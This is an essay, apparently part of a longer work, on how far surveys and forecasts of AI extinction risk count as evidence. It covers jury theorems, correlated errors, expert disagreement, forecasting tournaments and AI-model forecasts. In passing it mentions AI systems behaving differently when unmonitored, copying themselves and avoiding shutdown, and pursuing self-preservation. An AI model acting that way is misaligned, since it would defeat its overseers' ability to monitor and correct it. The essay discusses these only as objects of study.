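*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) shows how to calculate how strong a given vote is as evidence. Suppose 100 people vote, and each has a 60% chance of being right whatever the truth is. An optimistic vote is 1.5 times (0.6 / 0.4) as likely if superintelligence would go well as if it would go badly, so each optimist multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 1.5 and each pessimist divides them by 1.5. In a vote of 68 to 32, the 32 pessimists cancel out 32 optimists, leaving 36. The likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the power 36, or about two million, which reduces a 20% chance of disaster to roughly one in nine million.

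This formula depends only on the difference in votes between the two sides, not on the percentage. List compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously for guilt with a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493. The divided jury is more likely to be right, because its margin is 14 and the unanimous jury's is 12. The question behind the 68% figure had 2,704 respondents. A 68 to 32 split among that many people gives a margin of about 970 and a likelihood ratio more than 170 digits long. No questionnaire can justify that much confidence, so at least one of the assumptions must be badly wrong.

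The 60% figure is questionable because nobody knows how often AI researchers are right about questions like this one. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat competence as unknown and use the vote itself as evidence about it. The strength of the majority as evidence then depends on the size of the jury as well as the margin. This fits common sense, because jurors who split 507 to 493 seem little more reliable than coin tosses.

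The formula also assumes that voters are equally good at recognising good news and bad news. List shows that the result about margins fails without this assumption, and in a profession inclined to optimism, an optimistic majority can even be evidence of danger. Suppose each researcher has an 80% chance of being optimistic if superintelligence would go well and a 60% chance if it would go badly. In a poll of 100 researchers, we should then expect about 80 optimists in the safe world and about 60 in the dangerous one. If the poll finds 68, the likelihood ratio of safe to dangerous is about 0.07, which is strong evidence of danger. At least 71 of the 100 would have to be optimistic for the poll to favour safety.

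The 0.07 is no more reliable than the two million, because it also assumes that the voters are independent. But it shows that a majority isn't automatically evidence for what the majority believes. That depends on how the majority compares in size with the one we would expect even if the belief were false.

### How 2,704 answers can be worth ten

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Voters who have never spoken to one another can still lack it, because they may be influenced by the same evidence, concepts and methods, or even, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same noise or heat. AI researchers have read many of the same papers, learned similar methods and formed their impressions from the same few families of systems, so if that shared background is misleading, it misleads most of them at once.

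Statisticians can express the effect of shared errors as an effective number of opinions. If n people make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. This effective number is n when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1, because everyone is then making the same error. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in conversation, reduces 2,704 respondents to the equivalent of about ten independent ones.

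Surveying more people barely helps, because the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which here is ten, however large n becomes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found in a more general model that such limits tend to be low. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of AI models that judge other models' work.

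Errors in real panels can be much more strongly correlated than r = 0.1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items with known correct answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones.

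Researchers can test human experts in a similar way. Cooke and Kallen took questions with known answers and recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the truth. In one of the studies they analysed, the errors of every pair of experts were positively correlated. Nobody can run this test on opinions about superintelligence, because the answers aren't known.

Still, we can roughly estimate how much correlation reduces the ratio of two million by putting an effective number of votes into Condorcet's formula, although the formula strictly requires independent votes. Ten effective votes, split 68% to 32%, have a margin of 3.6, which gives a ratio of about 4.3 (1.5 to the power 3.6). If researchers' errors were as closely related as those of the nine language models, the survey would count as about 2.6 effective votes, and the ratio would be 1.45. That is almost exactly the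 ratio assumed at the start, although the agreement is partly luck.

Shared evidence also limits how much a majority's view counts, however many people are polled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer jury theorem that allows for shared evidence that is sometimes misleading. Under this theorem, a very large group is right when its evidence points the right way and wrong when it doesn't. Suppose there is a 70% chance that what researchers currently know about AI points to the right answer, whether that answer is safety or disaster. The majority of even a million researchers would then be right 70% of the time, and its likelihood ratio would be 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. An optimistic majority would lower a 20% chance of disaster to just under 10%.

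### When one more expert adds weight

Outsiders can't measure these correlations, but they can often find out how an expert came to hold an opinion. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use when two experts disagree: their arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Novices can seldom judge a technical argument directly, but they can notice when one side keeps answering the other's objections and gets no answer to its own. Goldman accepts this as a fair sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a polished debater can give the same impression.

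He is more sceptical about counting experts. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru. A second expert adds weight only if they are more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A follower who repeats the guru's claim 80% of the time, whether it is true or false, multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.8 / 0.8, or 1. A colleague who would agree with a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time multiplies it by 2.

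The colleague's opinion deserves that weight if the colleague ran a separate experiment, or looked for flaws in the first expert's reasons and found none. Most scientists do some of this, so Goldman allows that a novice may often presume partial independence. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that we should presume full independence unless we have evidence against it. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field so often take ideas from the same third person.

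Other philosophers think Goldman gives too little weight to the opinions of followers. *When experts disagree* (2006) denies that his principle about non-independent opinions holds in general and objects to an assumption in his formal argument. Jennifer Lackey made a related case in 2013, and Zach Barnett explains it in *Belief Dependence* with a story about cheating in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give another, but Chad copied from Beth. Chad's answer counts as some evidence if he checked Beth's working before copying it, or even if he only satisfied himself that she is good at logic. If he copied blindly, Lackey would say that he was not Beth's equal as a reasoner, so we don't need a special rule about dependence to disregard him.

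Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies and everyone is competent. Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people use its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. One method has failed on this chicken, and we have no more reason to think it was Dawn's than the other, so the odds are even. Barnett concludes that the weight of agreement depends on whether we could have predicted it. Once one person has applied the strut method, we know what the others who use it will say.

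His test works well on AI researchers. If knowing that someone builds language models and expects present methods to keep improving is enough to predict that they'll be an optimist, then the thousandth such optimist adds almost no evidence. An optimist we would have expected to be a pessimist adds more, such as a safety researcher who spent years looking for a particular failure and did not find it. So does a pessimist we would have expected to be an optimist.

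Goldman's harder problem is a bias shared by a whole field, because a novice can't correct for it by asking more of the field's members. He cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. When a group avoids unfavourable conclusions 95% of the time, one more favourable conclusion is weak evidence. An equally strong bias among AI researchers, in either direction, would matter more than whether a survey had 1,000 respondents or 3,000.

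### Disagreement among equals

So far, expert opinions have served as evidence for an outsider. Philosophers also argue about what an expert should do when an equally capable colleague who has seen the same evidence disagrees. Adam Elga and David Christensen defend versions of the conciliatory view, on which both should move their opinions towards each other's. Neither may dismiss the other simply for reaching the wrong answer, since they disagree about which answer is wrong. Thomas Kelly gives more weight to the reasons themselves, and notes that disagreement alone need not be a problem if one's opponents have been careless or haven't seen evidence that would change their minds (Kelly 2006). On the "steadfast" view, someone who has in fact judged the evidence correctly may stand firm even against an equal.

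An outsider who hasn't judged the evidence has no view of their own to defend. Barnett points out that both camps should let other people's opinions count when a person has nothing else to go on. Both camps also agree that independence matters. Elga thinks a further opinion should move us only to the extent that it is independent of those we have already counted, and Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

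Kelly's concern with reasons does matter for readers who have followed some of the debate. Suppose an optimist's argument persuaded someone to lower their estimate of the chance of disaster from 30% to 20%. If they then learn that most researchers are optimistic because of that same argument, they should hardly lower it further, since they have already counted that evidence. They may still lower it slightly because knowledgeable people examined the argument and found no flaw in it.

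Disagreement also limits what the experts themselves can claim to know. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) presents Sarah McGrath's argument that controversial moral beliefs don't amount to knowledge. A belief is controversial in this sense if someone denies it and we have no more reason to think that this person is mistaken than that we are. If the argument carries over to AI, no researcher knows whether superintelligence will go well or badly. Their opinions can still be evidence, just as a doctor's best guess is evidence about an undiagnosed illness.

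Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a consensus with a few dissenters can be stronger evidence than complete agreement, because complete agreement is what groupthink would produce. In the early twentieth century, several French physicists reported observing "N-rays", which do not exist, after their eminent colleague René Blondlot claimed to have discovered them.

Dellsén illustrates this with 100 experts, at least 51 of whom accept a theory. He supposes there is a 1% chance that nearly all the others followed the majority. If they didn't, each of them has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. With these numbers, the evidence for the theory is strongest when 95 experts accept it. When all 100 do, groupthink becomes a much more likely explanation, and the evidence is only about as strong as if 86 had accepted it.

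This reasoning does not strengthen the evidence from a 68 to 32 split. On Dellsén's assumptions, and leaving groupthink aside, we should expect about 95 acceptances if the theory is true and about 56 if it is false, and 68 is nearer to 56. The 32 dissenters are also far more than a token minority. They do make it implausible that AI researchers all repeat one official view, but that removes only one reason for distrust.

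Dellsén makes a more useful argument in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* (2018), which proposes that outsiders have more reason to trust what experts agree on when those experts disagree about many other things. AI researchers disagree about timelines and risks, which shows that they are willing to contradict each other. This gives some extra weight to their shared expectation that humanity will probably survive, but not to any particular estimate of the risk.

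### Why the climate consensus is stronger

The majority view in climate science is stronger evidence. Dellsén cites a study of journal abstracts which found that 97.1% of those that took a position accepted that human activity is partly responsible for recent warming. That majority is larger than 68%, but the more important difference is that the scientists didn't all rely on one temperature record and one computer model. If they had, the same error could have misled all of them.

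Thermometers on land, measurements at sea and satellites all show warming, and each has different faults. The physics also makes predictions that could have turned out false. A brighter sun should warm both the upper and lower atmosphere, whereas extra carbon dioxide should warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. Balloon and satellite measurements show that the stratosphere has cooled. Scientists collect new measurements every year, so they have a good chance of catching a mistaken model. They also use accepted theories as background assumptions when they test others, as Dellsén notes in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science*, so a false theory can cause unexpected problems in tests that weren't meant to check it.

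Together, independent methods can provide strong evidence because their likelihood ratios multiply. One line of evidence with a ratio of 1.5 is weak, but three independent lines with that ratio have a combined ratio of about 3.4, and ten have about 58. If ten people all rely on the same line of evidence, the combined ratio stays close to 1.5.

Superintelligence has no equivalent of the yearly temperature record. Researchers do get feedback from testing whether present systems follow instructions or behave differently when given signs that they are not being monitored. But those results tell us about superintelligence only if what holds for present systems also holds for much more capable ones, and that assumption is a large part of what optimists and pessimists disagree about. If it is wrong, all the tests are weakened as evidence about superintelligence, so they are less independent than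 they seem.

The comparison is slightly unfair to AI researchers, because attribution is about the cause of something that has already happened, while they are being asked about the future. A fairer comparison would be with forecasts of how much damage warming will do by 2100. That damage depends on what people decide in the meantime, and experts' answers vary more. The philosopher Miriam Solomon warns in *Scientific consensus needs dissent* against equating expert opinion with certainty, and thinks that laypeople can and should examine how a consensus came about. By that standard, a person can consistently trust climate scientists on attribution without trusting AI researchers as much on superintelligence.

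### How far to move

An optimistic majority should lower someone's estimate of danger if they think researchers would probably have noticed the danger by now, and if they haven't already taken the researchers' reasons into account. The estimates above that allow for shared evidence, or for a danger that may not be visible yet, mostly give likelihood ratios between 1 and about 4.5. For someone with no special knowledge, 1.5 is a sensible default. It would lower a 20% chance of disaster to about 14%, and even a ratio of 4 would leave it near 6%. Getting it below 1% would require a ratio of about 25, which nothing in the surveys supports.

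Readers could justify a larger change in their estimates if separate groups became optimistic for different reasons. For instance, it would be strong evidence if people who had tried hard to make AI systems misbehave, people who study how institutions respond to disasters, and forecasters with no stake in AI all reached very low estimates of the risk from different evidence. A thousand more replies to the same questionnaire would be much weaker evidence.

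The survey can also lower someone's estimate only so far, because the median researcher in the December 2024 survey put the risk of an extinction-level outcome at 10%. Someone who started at 50% can reasonably lower their estimate after seeing this. But for someone who started at 1%, the median is ten times their own estimate, so the survey should raise it if they trust those researchers at all, even though most respondents are optimists.

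## Judging which experts know most about this question

The median AI researcher's 10% is only one of several expert estimates, which differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The AI safety leaders polled in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Their poll covered a broader set of outcomes, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than sixtyfold.

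Someone who can't assess the technical arguments can still find out whether each group's members know this particular subject and how their earlier forecasts turned out. They can also find out what happens when members spend time with people who disagree, and who joins the group.

### Knowledge of the subject

Many people who build AI know little about the research on how it might go wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Of the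 respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

People who knew the safety terms were more worried. One of these terms was "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

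The data support only a weak version of that claim. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Roughly 25 respondents knew what scalable oversight was, so the 15% is about four people. The sample also included a few safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship programme. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A few people who know all the terms and are very worried could produce much of such a small correlation.

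The 2023 AI Impacts survey seems to contradict Field, because researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. If ignorance made people complacent, their median should have been lower.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. AI Impacts also reports that people who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar but somewhat higher numbers. So concern rises slightly with familiarity in both surveys, and a rise that small may not change the median when most people answer in round numbers.

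The surveys also measured different things. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could well agree that people overstate it, if they keep meeting people who say 50%. In Field's sample, 43% thought that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have thought both. People can also have an idea without knowing its name: 51% of Field's respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI, although most barely knew the term for the theory that predicts them.

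Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that studying the risk makes people better at estimating it. People who know that a "trine" is an angle of 120 degrees between two planets are more likely than others to believe in astrology, just as people who can explain how a vaccine trains the immune system are more likely to trust vaccines. But their knowledge is a reason to defer to them only in the case of vaccines.

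Field ran a small experiment that could have tested whether reading the arguments makes people worried or whether people who are already worried are more likely to read them. Each respondent read one of four texts chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance. This is only a weak reason to doubt that exposure to the arguments makes people worried, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text.

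The same uncertainty affects estimates from people who study AI risk for a living. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the 272 specialists in the MIT study, which defined catastrophe loosely, gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on current trends. They put five above 10% if the world adopted reasonable, cost-effective precautions. The drop shows that they don't simply give a high number to anything labelled "AI risk", but their numbers could still be inaccurate, and pessimists may be more likely to become risk specialists.

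### Forecasting record

The Forecasting Research Institute set superforecasters against specialists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, with prizes for well-argued explanations. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median answers of the superforecasters and of the 30 or so AI experts:

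| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Neither figure includes a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive, which is one reason both are lower than the AI Impacts median.

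Three years after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of its 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields as almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen.

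Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6% likely.

On average, the experts gave the four results about 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which is evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so it would be a mistake to multiply the ratios for the four questions, which would give about 65.

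Specialists may also tend to expect fast progress in their own technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the tournament's climate experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. The AI experts may have had the same tendency in a field where progress happened to be fast, which would have made their forecasts more accurate.

Experts have kept underestimating AI since then. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Alexander (2026), in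 *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one.

### From pace to danger

A group that underestimates the pace of AI may also underestimate the danger, and the institute's figures show roughly how much this matters. After the tournament, it asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1% on that assumption, compared with 0.225% for extinction by AI without the assumption. The corresponding medians for the experts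 were 6% and 2%.

Correcting the superforecasters' known mistake should therefore raise their estimate, perhaps by a factor of four or more. But the two groups still differed by a factor of six when both assumed the technology would arrive. When the deadline moved to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so some of the remaining gap came from disagreement about how soon disaster might follow.

The accuracy check does not directly show who is right about the danger. In the tournament data, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. Choosing only the most accurate participants would have left much the same spread of opinion.

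Waiting to see who is right won't help much either. The economist and journalist Tim Harford notes that the usual way to test a forecast is to set a deadline and wait, which is "not wholly satisfactory" if the forecast is the death of everyone (Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*). Survival would barely distinguish the two groups. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100 and the AI experts gave it 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. Someone who had trusted both groups equally would then favour the superforecasters by 50.7% to 49.3%. Extinction would favour the experts by a ratio of about eight, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

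In ordinary forecasting, researchers avoid this problem by scoring each forecaster on many questions. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 500 events and about 50 of them happen, the forecaster is well calibrated, though no single event could have shown this. Extinction is a single event, and there is little evidence that skill on other questions carries over to it. Most of that evidence covers political questions that resolved within two years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, cites one study of forecasts 25 years ahead, in which experts beat simple base rates on at least some kinds of question but were much less accurate than over short periods.

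Arvind Narayanan thinks that probabilities of AI extinction are too unreliable for policy, but his objection is specific to existential risk. He advises the LEAP forecasting panel and considers it extremely valuable, according to AI as Normal Technology. Harford suggests that forecasting smaller AI disasters as well would partly address the objection. Forecasters who correctly predict how often AI causes a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage would deserve somewhat more trust about larger losses.

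The tournament also tried a way to judge forecasters without waiting for the outcomes. It rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say about the distant future. Those who did this best gave lower risk estimates. The five best AI experts had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. This is weak evidence for the sceptics' view, because five people are very few and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

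Other evidence favours the worried side. A commenter under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* listed forecasters with outstanding recent records, including the team Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, who gave higher risks than the average superforecaster. Metaculus put the risk of extinction by AI by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The list was short, and the commenter, who was worried about AI, chose it by hand, but it shows that forecasters with good records can give estimates well above that median.

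In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they run little risk of embarrassment. That may be true, but the pattern could also reflect what many pessimists think, which is that AI will be useful and mostly well behaved until it becomes much more capable than people. Anyone who believed that would forecast an ordinary few years followed by disaster.

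### Eight weeks of argument

If the two sides disagreed only because one had not heard the other's best arguments, a long discussion should narrow the gap. Participants in the 2022 tournament hardly changed their views, but critics suggested that the participants had not engaged deeply enough or had not met people who could explain the case for concern. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One participant also doubted that written comment threads could settle such a complicated question.

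Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project. They chose 22 people who disagreed strongly. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists whom the team expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. "Existential catastrophe" here meant only extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years.

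For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's view. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could transform the world this century, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

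The sceptics' median estimate for 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even that small convergence came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that was something like an argument, which was that they better understood how often other species have died out since humans appeared.

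These results count against Field's explanation of scepticism. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, 80 hours of study should have changed some minds. But the sceptics may have been an unusual group, since the researchers picked people who had already heard some of the arguments in the tournament and kept their estimates low.

A commenter under Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* drew a stronger conclusion, writing that if a long and complicated argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. The commenter has a point, because most long arguments about the future turn out to be wrong. But the concerned participants, several of whom had strong public forecasting records, also listened to intelligent people for weeks without adopting their view. Since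 both sides responded to each other in the same way, we can't conclude from the experiment that one side reasons badly.

The study was more successful at finding out what the two sides disagree about. Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive, giving about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed much more on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

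The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be difficult. The concerned group started from what has happened to many large animals since a more intelligent species arrived. They were also more willing to rely on arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first. Another commenter thought this difference followed from the positions themselves, because people who expect the future to resemble the past can cite the record, while anyone who expects a break with it has to offer a theory.

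The researchers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A negative answer would reassure the concerned group, and a positive one would worry the sceptics. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

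An example from the report illustrates the size of that effect. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of coming true. If it does, the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The bad news more than triples the sceptic's estimate but still leaves it far from 20%, so an outsider shouldn't expect the events of the next few years to bring the two groups together.

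Many of the sceptics considered even their own low estimates of the risk worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Who becomes an expert

Groups of experts can differ in their forecasts simply because people with different views choose different jobs. Suppose that among 1,000 graduates with no special knowledge of AI, 100 put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and 900 put it at 2%, for an average of 4.8%. Forty of the worried graduates go into safety research and ten take jobs building AI, while ten of the others go into safety research and 400 build AI. The average estimate will then be 24% among safety researchers and 2.7% among builders. A survey of the two professions would find a ninefold disagreement, although nobody had learned anything about the risk from their work.

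The example is invented, but both kinds of sorting probably happen. People who think a technology could kill everyone have good reason not to build it, and those who fear it most have good reason to work on preventing disaster. The two effects may not be equally strong. Some worried people join AI companies because they think they can make the work safer, which reduces the difference between the professions.

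The same sorting seems to have happened in the 2022 tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of its superforecasters, so the experts were more likely to have been worried about AI before the tournament began. The high drop-out rate among experts may have made this worse. One commenter argued that spending months forecasting the end of the world is unusual for a busy specialist, so the experts who stayed may be unusually open to unconventional ideas. Staying was less unusual for superforecasters, who already made forecasts as a hobby or profession.

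Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title by accurately forecasting short-term questions, where the status quo usually holds, so people who habitually expect little change do well. That habit would produce a low estimate of extinction risk whether or not AI is dangerous, and it may also have caused their poor forecasts of AI progress.

Money and reputation also give experts incentives in both directions. AI engineers can earn a great deal from a technology that they would have to abandon, or at least slow down, if they came to think it was likely to be disastrous. Safety researchers depend on funders who believe the risk is serious. Open Philanthropy, for example, paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. Alarm can also benefit a company. Harford observes that one reason to make a prediction is to get attention,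 which the sellers of AI certainly have.

The rewards aren't only financial. A commenter on the collaboration said that if the pessimists are right, AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history. Superforecasters have less at stake in who is right, although they may find it easier to keep a reputation for sober judgement by giving a low estimate. Someone who gave extinction a 20% chance could be mocked for decades if it didn't happen, but if it did, no one would be left to criticise a forecast of 0.4%.

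These incentives don't show that anyone is wrong, and a reader who dismissed people because of them would have to dismiss everyone. They are more useful for finding opinions that self-selection and self-interest can't explain. Geoffrey Hinton spent his career developing neural networks, then left Google in 2023 and warned about them, so he can't have entered the field because he feared it. A safety researcher who concludes that the danger is small, and that their own job is less important than they thought, deserves similar attention. Some of the concerned participants in the collaboration lowered their estimates when governments began to respond, which also counts in their favour.

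Field's industry respondents were more inclined than academics to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, as you would expect from their jobs. But against their incentives, they disagreed more firmly than academics, and even than safety researchers, with the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. There were only about 14 of them, so this is at most a reason not to assume that people in industry say whatever suits their employers.

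### Forecasts made by AI models

AI models don't choose a career, and they can now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard of their risk estimates, which the institute launched that September. The dashboard takes the median of four leading models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people, the table compares the dashboard's launch figures with two sets of human answers to a similar question.

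| AI catastrophe by | AI models, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2.13% |

The models gave more pessimistic forecasts than either group of people, though their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). When Harford quoted the dashboard in October, the figure for 2050 was under 5%, so it may have moved by more than a percentage point in a few weeks. When each model assumed that AI would advance faster over the next six months than it had forecast, its estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

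These figures are only a partly independent check on the human experts. Developers train language models on human writing, which includes the AI risk debate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model also searches the web and reads sources before it answers, so it can look up the same surveys that people later compare its forecast with. The models' 12.3% for 2100 is almost the same as the 12% from the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. That may be a coincidence, but a model that had read the tournament report could produce that number without any new reasoning. Two companies built all four models, so the models' agreement with one another adds little, for the same reason that the nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

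The models' good record also comes from questions unlike the one at issue here. Alexander reports that AI forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress, as humans do, and that in a test about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. How dangerous superintelligence would be is largely a conditional question. Asking AI whether AI will be dangerous is also circular, because if the models were untrustworthy in the way that pessimists fear, their forecasts on this subject would be untrustworthy too.

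The dashboard is still useful for tracking change. The institute can ask the models the same questions every week, under many assumptions, which no human panel would tolerate. A sudden rise in the estimate would be a good reason to find out what text the models had processed. The level of the estimate deserves about as much weight as a well-informed reader's careful summary of the existing debate.

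### Asking each group about what it knows

No group does best on every test, but a reader can rely on different groups for different parts of the question. Rosenberg and colleagues found four main sources of disagreement: how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than people, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger.

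AI researchers' forecasts of the speed of AI progress deserve more weight than superforecasters', since they were less wrong in the one direct comparison. Even the researchers' estimates probably need adjusting towards faster progress. Specialists in pathogens, weapons and disasters know most about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Superforecasters are probably the best guides to how governments and companies will react, because many of the questions they built their record on were about how institutions behave.

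Deciding whether advanced AI would develop dangerous goals is the hardest part. Safety researchers have studied this question most, but they are also the group most affected by self-selection. So a reader has more reason to look at what they have observed in existing systems, and at how other researchers explain those observations, than to adopt the safety researchers' probability estimates.

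## Combining many estimates into one

Ten experts estimate the chance that a new AI system will cause a catastrophe. Nine say 1% and one says 90%. An official who has to put one figure in a briefing could write 1%, 2% or 9.9%, and each would be a correct summary under some standard rule for combining estimates.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The fifth and sixth answers in order are both 1% | 1% |
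| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest answers and average the other eight | 1% |
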